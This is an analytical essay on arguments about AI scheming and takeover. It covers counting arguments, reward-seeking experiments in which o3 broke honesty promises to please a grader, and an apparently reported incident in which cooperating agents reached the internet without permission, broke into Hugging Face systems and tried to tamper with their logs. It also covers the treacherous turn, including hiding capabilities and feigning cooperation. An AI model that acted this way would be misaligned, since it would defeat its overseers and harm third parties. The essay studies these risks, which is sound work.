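The rudder example is also easy because "no more than 20 degrees" is a precise requirement. Nobody has an equally precise definition of harming people. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, note that even stating safety objectives formally can be difficult for complex tasks. This difference between flight software and advanced AI is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove such an AI safe in every way that matters, but it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

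Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem concerns AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They say it has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

The proof constructs a program *G* from the AI itself. *G* takes as input another program, *P*, and a record of the AI's reasoning about *P*. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that *P* always stops, *G* runs *P* on that same input and returns something different from *P*'s output. Otherwise, *G* stops at once. People who trust the AI can prove that *G* always stops, because *G* only runs programs that the AI has correctly approved. But an accurate AI can never approve *G*. If it did, someone could give *G* its own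 code and the record of the approval. *G* would then keep running itself on the same input and never stop, so the approval would be false.

The theorem is correct, but it would prove too much if it showed that AI must reason less well than people. Suppose that Alice is a mathematician who never makes a false claim, that a computer could in principle simulate her reasoning, and that her colleague Bob trusts her. Bob can prove that the version of *G* built from Alice's reasoning always stops, but Alice can't, so by the same definition she lacks human-level reasoning. The definition requires a reasoner to solve even puzzles built from its own reasoning, which no accurate and trusted person could do either. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result does not rule out systems that are accurate, trusted and human-level in looser senses of those words.

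## Counting arguments about what AI will want

People who expect advanced AI to turn against humans often argue that far more of an AI's possible goals are bad than good, so it will probably end up with a bad one. The most careful version of this argument is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training or testing to gain power later for its own ends.

Developers train a model by scoring what it does and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the score, or "reward". Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a model that earns reward by collecting gold coins. If it is not a schemer, it has to want gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants them in the long run and performs well in order to gain the power to pursue them.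 Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, assuming that scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. So more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not rely mainly on this version, because training might favour one kind of model over the other. Suppose Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. He will probably eat Chinese food if he picks a restaurant at random, but the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters if he much prefers Mexican food.

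Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument". He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Based on this and other considerations, he estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

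### The overfitting parallel

A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. It generalises if it does well on both. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, offer this parallel to the strict argument:

1. Networks that generalise have to give fairly specific answers to new examples.
2. Networks that overfit can give almost any answers to new examples.
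3. So more possible networks overfit than generalise.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

Their example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained networks to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function is a rule that gives one answer for each pair, and it could assign any of those sums to any pair. The 992 training problems fix only 992 of the answers, which leaves 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions that get every training problem right, a number with about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet the trained networks generalise to new problems.

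Neural networks can represent functions that generalise badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training networks to get one set of examples right and a separate set wrong. On a simple task with two classes, the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers found such networks close to every stage they checked of an ordinary training run, which still ended with a network that scored 98.5% on new examples.

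### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Elsewhere, its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a famous example. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three methods of drawing it give three answers:

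- **Pick two points on the circle and join them.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lies between the other two corners, which happens 1/3 of the time.
- **Pick a point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there.** The chord is longer if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
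- **Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there.** The chord is longer if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and "at random" does not specify which set to use. The same problem arises with AI. If we spread our credence evenly over every goal that could earn high reward, a model is almost certain to be a schemer, but if we spread it evenly over three categories (schemers, models that want reward, and models that want what their developers intended), the probability is only 1/3.

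Belrose and Pope conclude that we should reject the principle of indifference altogether. But Bertrand's problem has a definite answer once we know how someone draws the chord. Likewise, a count of possible AIs could be informative if it matched how training works.

### Counting networks instead of functions

In the discussion beneath the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others defended a corrected argument based on counting algorithms, the different ways of computing an answer, rather than functions. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and simple functions have the most algorithms that compute them.

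Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes up 20 of them, and the other 80 can have any values without affecting the answers, so there are 2⁸⁰ versions of this program. A program that memorises the training problems needs 60 bits to store them. That leaves only 40 bits to determine what it does with new problems, so there are at most 2⁴⁰ versions. Programs that generalise are therefore about a trillion times more common, even though they all compute the same function.

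Something similar seems to be true of neural networks. Huang and colleagues found that networks that generalise well tend to lie in wide regions of parameter space, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on performance on the training examples. One of their networks had about 270,000 parameters. In that many dimensions, a region 1% wider in every direction has more than 10¹¹⁶⁵ times the volume, so training is far more likely to end up in the wider region.

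In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) compared two larger networks, one trained normally and one deliberately trained to generalise badly. They estimated that the badly generalising network occupied a smaller region, though they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The result is still evidence that one kind of count gives the right answer about overfitting, and it comes from work by Belrose, who had co-written the essay against counting arguments.

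Even this count depends on the training data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With a small fraction, training found networks that generalised badly and occupied large regions. Much better networks also fitted those few images, but their regions were so small that training never found them. Adding data shrank the regions around the bad networks faster than those around the better ones, until the better networks' regions were relatively large.

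The overfitting parallel therefore does not refute an argument that counts parameter settings. But that argument assumes that schemers occupy more of parameter space than non-schemers, and listing possible goals such as paperclips, staples and happiness does not establish this. Nobody has measured how much of the space each group occupies. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates like theirs could eventually help detect scheming.

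Another defence is that schemers are simpler. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in a later comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two views of the same argument, since "any goal" takes less information to specify than "helpfulness". Carlsmith doubts that the difference matters much. Suppose a model already understands 2⁵⁰ concepts, including honesty and reward. Picking out one of them as a goal takes about 50 bits, or perhaps 50 parameters out of a trillion. If the model can take 10,000 steps of computation on each input and a schemer uses ten of them to work out that it should behave well, that reasoning takes up 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, but guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it.

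Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, but thinks the effect could be tiny. He also points out that anyone asking about a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so it doesn't matter how rare those abilities are among possible networks.

### How far the parallel holds

The claim about numbers is at least as secure for overfitting as for scheming. It follows from arithmetic that almost all functions that fit the training problems overfit. Schemers outnumber non-schemers only if scheming is a good strategy, and Carlsmith gives reasons it might not be. For example, training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model behaves well to protect them.

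Both strict arguments also need an unstated premise that training tends to produce whatever is more numerous. The addition example shows that this is false of functions, and the strict argument about goals gives no separate reason to believe it of goals. So the parallel succeeds against that argument.

A defender could say that goals are different because they explain behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to the most basic variables, the ones that explain the others. Suppose an AI had a "goal slot", a separate component that stored its goal, and the rest of the system pursued whatever goal the slot held. On Huemer's view, we might then spread our credence evenly over goals but not over behaviours.

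Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to learn much that is useless for its current one. They see goals mainly as a way of summarising behaviour. Whether they are right is partly an empirical question. But even if an AI had a goal slot, training could still favour some goals over others, so a defender of the counting argument would need evidence about that too.

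The parallel with overfitting is less damaging to the hazy argument. Belrose and Pope also construct a hazy argument that the possibility of overfitting deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to overfit. That conclusion is clearly wrong now, but it was reasonable before anyone had trained large networks successfully. Researchers dropped it because of evidence about overfitting, and nobody has comparable evidence about scheming.

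The restaurant example shows why a count can be weak evidence. Suppose we think Bob is equally likely to pick a restaurant at random or to go to one that serves his favourite cuisine. His favourite is as likely to be Mexican as Chinese. With ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, the probability that he eats Chinese food is 0.5 × 10/11 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.70. Without the count it would be 0.5. It is therefore too strong to say that the count provides no evidence, although it would add very little if we had good reason to think Bob always follows his tastes.

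People also took a long time to find methods that avoid overfitting. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network and a simpler linear model of similar size on the same 50,000 images. Both models got every training image right, but the neural network scored 92% on new images and the linear model only 49%. The amount of data matters too. Caballero and colleagues found that performance on arithmetic improves sharply, but only after a delay.

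Researchers could tell which methods worked against overfitting by testing networks on new examples. That test is much less useful against scheming, because a schemer would try to do well on new examples too. Success against overfitting is therefore only limited evidence that developers will avoid scheming, though the strict counting argument still fails.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming cannot justify a figure that low, so they need separate evidence against scheming. They mention, for instance, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle clues suggest that it could escape. But a language model's answer can already depend on a single word, such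 as "not". This general tendency is some evidence against scheming, but far too weak to justify odds of a thousand to one.

### Creationism and the space of possible minds

Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work, and infer that evolution could never have found one. They treat a protein as the result of a single random draw, but natural selection keeps small improvements, and working proteins often resemble one another. The human proteins for detecting red and green light are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other.

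Gyges finds the same mistake in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits, and notes that any claim about all of them has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. That is a good reason not to assume every possible AI would be kind, but developers do not draw minds at random. They start from existing systems and human data, and they can study each model before making the next.

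This parallel with proteins refutes the claim that a friendly AI is too rare to find, if rarity is the only reason given. It has less force against Carlsmith's worry about schemers. Natural selection can find working proteins because organisms with broken ones tend to leave fewer offspring. But training rewards good behaviour, and a schemer behaves well during training, so training might not remove it.

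In 2026, critics used Bertrand's chord paradox, in which a probability depends on how a random chord is chosen, against counting arguments about superintelligence. Defenders replied that the choice of method matters much less for AI. Bertrand's answers range from 1/4 to 1/2, but the defenders argued that nearly every way of counting possible minds makes friendly ones extremely rare, unless we build detailed information about human values into the count.

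The defenders may be right about minds before training, but training adds a lot of detailed information. Functions that recognise dogs are also extremely rare under nearly every way of counting that doesn't build in information about dogs, and developers supply that information with labelled photographs. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asks why the argument from rarity does not rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and chatbots, all of which work. Because friendly minds are rare, developers have to supply a lot of information about what they want, but we can't infer from that rarity whether their training methods supply enough.

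### Experiments on what training selects

The same commenter cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of other strategies would have fitted the new training data, but the AI learned the intended one.

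A similar ambiguity arises in language models. Developers often use an automated grader to score a model's work. A model that tries to get high scores usually behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards what they want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training instead of stating the grader's preferences in a prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

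They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards task completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
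| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided more with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, its choices changed comparatively little over training. In another experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

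The number of goals an AI could have gives us no reason to expect any of these figures. They depend on what the training rewarded and how long it lasted. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments, by MacDiarmid and colleagues among others, in which training models to cheat made them behave worse in unrelated situations. Developers could partly prevent this by asking for behaviour closer to what they rewarded.

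The experiment does not show whether o3 was scheming or wanted the grader's approval for its own sake, which Carlsmith counts as a different kind of misalignment. A schemer would also try to please the grader, as a way of gaining power later. If o3 did want approval for its own sake, training favoured one specific goal over a vast number of others, contrary to what the strict counting argument would lead us to expect.

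A variation on the method might show whether a model is a schemer. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that pleasing the grader leads to more power later, and teach another copy that it does not. A schemer should try harder to please the grader in the first case, while a model that wants approval for its own sake should behave much the same in both.

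## Whether the case for AI takeover also applies to corporations and other feedback loops

The number of bad goals an AI could have is only one reason people give for expecting a takeover. Grace tests the broader three-step case by replacing the AI systems with corporations and leaving nearly everything else alone:

| Premise | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because such systems are useful. | Corporations pursue goals, because doing so is profitable. |
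| Conflict | Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals we want, and most goals give it a reason to compete with us for resources. | Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals we want, and most goals give it a reason to compete with us for resources. |
| Control | AI systems will outdo any individual, so they could take control of the future. | Corporations outdo any individual, so they could take control of the future. |

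If this reasoning were good, we should expect corporations to end humanity or permanently take over its future. Corporations cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to do either.

The premise about goals is more secure for corporations than for future AI, because we can already watch corporations pursue goals. The premise about conflict applies to corporations at least as well as to AI, since maximising a company's revenue is a standard example of a dangerous AI goal. Whether the premise about control applies depends on what "superhuman" means. Grace uses it for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and large organisations already meet that standard at many tasks. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. On this definition, the argument about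 corporations is as strong as the one about AI.

Grace considers three replies: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside; their parts work toward different goals; and they are not smart enough to take over the world. Grace answers that none of these points is in the original argument, so anyone who relies on them must add premises that are true of AI but not of corporations.

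Another reply is that governments are a better comparison than corporations. According to *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, the most powerful governments are much stronger than any company, and companies might also have nuclear weapons if governments allowed it. Governments have apparently come close to using nuclear weapons, and some have seized great power and caused disasters, although none has ruled everybody. This record makes the parallel less reassuring, but it does not show that powerful organisations will probably end humanity, so the three-step case still proves too much as it stands.

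### The repaired argument

With the missing differences written in, the argument for a takeover is:

1. People will build AI systems that consistently pursue long-term goals.
2. Permanently disempowering humanity would serve some of those goals better than anything else the systems could do.
3. Those systems will be able to overpower everyone else, including people who have AI systems of their own.
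4. They will cooperate well enough to do it.
5. They will not need help from people who might refuse.
6. So AI systems will probably take control of the future from humans.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an earlier version of the argument, with six premises. One is that misaligned AI systems' attempts to gain power will grow until they disempower all of humanity. Corporations have never disempowered all of humanity, so someone who accepts this premise about AI must have a reason that does not apply to corporations.

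One such reason is that software is easy to copy. Even a company with a million employees has only about one in 8,000 of the world's people, and it cannot copy its best employees. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) notes that a large enough population of cooperating AI systems might seize power through numbers alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does today, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million such researchers.

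Defenders of the argument often add that developers will keep making AI more capable, so eventually some system will be able to overpower humanity. One critic replies that the same reasoning applies to soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier steadily more powerful, and the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with only 168 men. Yet no single soldier is about to conquer the world, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. So to show that a system could overpower humanity, defenders need evidence that some AI systems will become far more capable than the rest, or that the systems meant to protect us will join the attack.

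A 2026 incident described by Chan and colleagues shows that AI agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. But they did this while working on tests, and it is much harder for agents to cooperate in a long struggle against people who are trying to stop them.

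The premise that AI doesn't need people has the least support today, since people still run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on. It would become more plausible if robots could maintain those industries, or if governments and armies handed more of their work to AI.

### Whether an AI would want that much power

Arguments predicting an AI takeover usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money or survival, help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help an AI achieve its goals, that the AI will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the argument for a takeover, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, Thorstad has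 plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Whether a takeover attempt is worthwhile depends on the agent's chance of success and on what it values. Suppose an AI can get 60% of what it wants by working within the law, while a takeover attempt would get it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. A corporation's chance is close to zero, so it does better by selling things, however bad its goals are. An AI with a 90% chance does better by trying. But if the AI also cares about people, and disempowering them would cancel 40% of the value of success, the attempt is worth only 54% (0.9 × 0.6), and the AI does better by working within the law.

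*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. In some cases, an agent with unknown goals will probably choose the more powerful position. But many real options offer different kinds of power, and we can't rank them without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will mainly want the power to prevent the few it hates, while one that is hard to please will want the power to bring about its few favourites.

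Near-absolute power is an exception, because it lets an agent get almost anything it might want. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is much more informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have strong rivals. This gives defenders a principled reason to treat a superintelligence differently from a corporation. It also means they can't use the desire for power as separate support for their argument until they show that near-absolute power is within reach.

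The AI must also care little enough about people to take over. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some unwanted goals. For example, an AI that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But a misaligned AI may pose no threat to humanity, for instance if it slightly overvalues green tea. Thorstad argues that more capable systems understand people's wishes better and so make fewer crude mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

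That answer is weak evidence, because a scheming AI would give the same one. Knowing what is right also doesn't guarantee doing it, and o3 often broke its promise of honesty in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. Thorstad's examples don't show that AI systems will care enough about people, though he is right that nobody has shown they will care so little.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, compares the number of options open to an AI. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which is a single state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. If we assign four different rewards to these four states in every possible way, the highest reward is in the room in three quarters of the assignments, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

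Thorstad answers with a parallel argument that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states in which the AI only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has three, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve. The same reasoning then implies that most AI systems will choose to count sheep forever. If that is true, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is false because an AI would see that the nine states are much alike, then the number of states does not determine what the AI will prefer, and the reasoning about shutdown fails too.

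A defender could say that differences between states of the outside world matter to most goals, while differences between ways of counting sheep do not. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what AI systems will value, and the theorem does not prove it. Bales and colleagues recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have.

### Why a feedback loop is not enough

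Some AI systems might become far more capable than the rest if AI could improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Grace notes that technology already helps to improve technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for instance, and this has not produced sudden runaway growth. To predict such growth, we need to know how strong the feedback is, not just that it exists.

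A common way to model this is with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*

Here *A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, *c* sets the initial speed, and *p* is the strength of the feedback. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, which gives exponential growth. If *p* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

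Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year, so that capability initially grows at 10% a year whatever *p* is:

| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

When *p* is 1.5, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)². The denominator reaches zero after 20 years, so *A* becomes infinite. In general, this takes 1/(*c*(*p* − 1)) years. All three columns describe a loop in which AI improves AI, but only the last describes an explosion.

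Capability cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before year 20, but growth could still be fast until then. If the equation held only until *A* reached 400, capability would still have risen a hundredfold in the previous nine years. If growth had to be slow because it couldn't continue forever, bacteria could not multiply exponentially, yet they do until they run short of food or space.

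Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies one likely place for the equation to fail. Improvement happens in rounds, and each round takes time. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling in chip speed takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that this can happen only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a round can never take less than three months, speed will stay finite, but it will eventually double every three months, a 16-fold gain each year.

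### Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that people who expect self-improving AI to become vastly more intelligent than humans have not justified their assumptions about growth. For example, he criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If design ability grows more slowly than intelligence, each round of self-improvement could bring a smaller gain than the last.

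Harris's *Summary* of the paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become anywhere near 33 million times more intelligent. It also cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential improvements in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

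But whether gains are linear depends partly on the scale. Researchers usually measure chess ability by Elo ratings, which Ord points out are logarithms of a player's strength. Adding 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also means that an exponential curve on some test of AI is not by itself evidence of an explosion, because the feedback depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

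*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, gives two further replies to such criticisms. One is that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. The other is that data on machine learning make strong growth plausible, which directly answers Thorstad's complaint that the growth assumptions lack support.

### Estimates of the feedback in AI research

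To estimate *p*, Chan and colleagues use a standard economic model of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

In this model, *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The number λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The assumption is that once AI does all the research, doubling *A* doubles *E*. We can then replace *E* with a multiple of *A*, which gives the earlier equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

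They take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 study of three subfields of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *p* is about 1.39 and each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

The estimates are very uncertain. An explosion requires λ/β to exceed 1, and the central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90% intervals together extend from 0.38 to 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill attribute to better software may have depended on better hardware. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

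The average λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the standard model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, *p* would be about 1.28, and growth would still accelerate.

A more serious question is whether doubling *A* doubles research labour. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic argues that identical copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. The co-author replies that copies of a talented engineer could learn new skills and develop new ideas, while a company that hired more people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agrees that a few copies would be useful but expects diminishing returns from a company full of them. If ten times as many AI workers did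 the work of only five times as many researchers, *p* would fall from 1.39 to about 0.97, and progress would gradually slow instead of exploding.

Training also takes time, and large runs can last three months or more. If each doubling of *A* required a new three-month run, the time per doubling could fall only from four and a half months to three, so progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast as it is now. Developers may avoid this limit by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that deliver several doublings in one run. Computing power could also limit progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

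All these figures assume that AI does all of the research, which might eventually set it apart from earlier technologies. Chip design software helps engineers with part of their work, but AI could replace researchers at more and more tasks. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, people would still have to do the other 74%, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The limit would be ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

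A temporary acceleration could still matter for the argument about takeover. If one developer's AI progressed ten times as fast as today for six months while its rivals kept to today's pace, it would make five years' worth of progress in that time. That could give it a lead over everyone else that no soldier has ever had.

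## Arguments that no safety test could overturn

Developers could test a powerful AI many times in a closed environment and release it only if it always behaved well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such tests might show very little. A hostile AI that understood its situation would know that people correct or shut down systems that misbehave. It would therefore cooperate while it was weak and act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this change of behaviour the treacherous turn. Carlsmith's schemers are systems of this kind.

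Such an AI might also hide how capable it is. Bostrom imagined one that deliberately fails some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm, and disguises its planning in case its programmers inspect its internal workings. It might even let them shut it down if it predicted that they would build a successor with similar goals.

If a safe AI and a hostile one would both behave well, it seems no amount of good behaviour could show that an AI is safe. Some critics think this makes the argument suspect.

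### The comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning with a reply that some religious philosophers give to the problem of evil. The problem starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. No greater good seems to require the deer's suffering, so probably none does, and God probably does not exist.

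Sceptical theists argue that even if the deer's suffering seems pointless, we can't conclude that it probably is. They hold that we have no good reason to think the goods we know about are representative of all the goods there are, so the suffering may serve a good we don't understand. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI's seeming kind doesn't show that it is kind, since a superintelligence could have plans we fail to detect.

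Critics of sceptical theism argue that this doubt extends too far. Suppose a sceptical theist finds an injured child in the woods. If she cannot tell whether the child's suffering serves a greater good, she cannot tell whether a rescue would prevent that good, and she seems to lose her reason to help. The critics conclude that something is wrong with sceptical theism. Its defenders deny that it takes away her reason to help.

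Danaher suggests that Bostrom's doubt could spread similarly, though only among our beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its abilities, one may already be doing so. His examples of AIs that might be are Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.

The suspicion might discredit the reasoning that led to it. People rely every day on machines that have worked well so far, and it seems absurd to stop. Danaher likens the treacherous turn to David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct in a sense, though everyone sensibly ignores it in daily life. Alternatively, the suspicion might be justified, in which case we should be more alarmed than Bostrom, stop all AI research, and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive us. Danaher does not choose between these outcomes. He thinks both sides need to agree on how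 plausible a scenario must be before it deserves serious attention.

Sunrises are a poor comparison because the sun gains nothing by rising on time, whereas a hostile AI would gain something by passing a test. A dishonest employee likewise has a reason to handle small sums carefully, and we can suspect the employee without doubting that the sun will rise. We also need not suspect every machine, because a system can take a treacherous turn only if it can plan and can recognise that people are judging it. Watson showed no sign of either ability. It could have been hiding them only if its engineers had accidentally built something far beyond any other machine of the time.

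This defence of Bostrom is less reassuring now than when Danaher wrote. The main examples then were a self-driving car and a quiz-playing program, but current models can make plans and can often recognise tests, which makes the more alarming outcome harder to dismiss.

### The charge that the case is unfalsifiable

A theory is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.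 Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight because developers trained the models until they sounded friendly.

Barnett and colleagues answer with an analogy. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everyone. One could even say that most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody would suspect poison for that reason.

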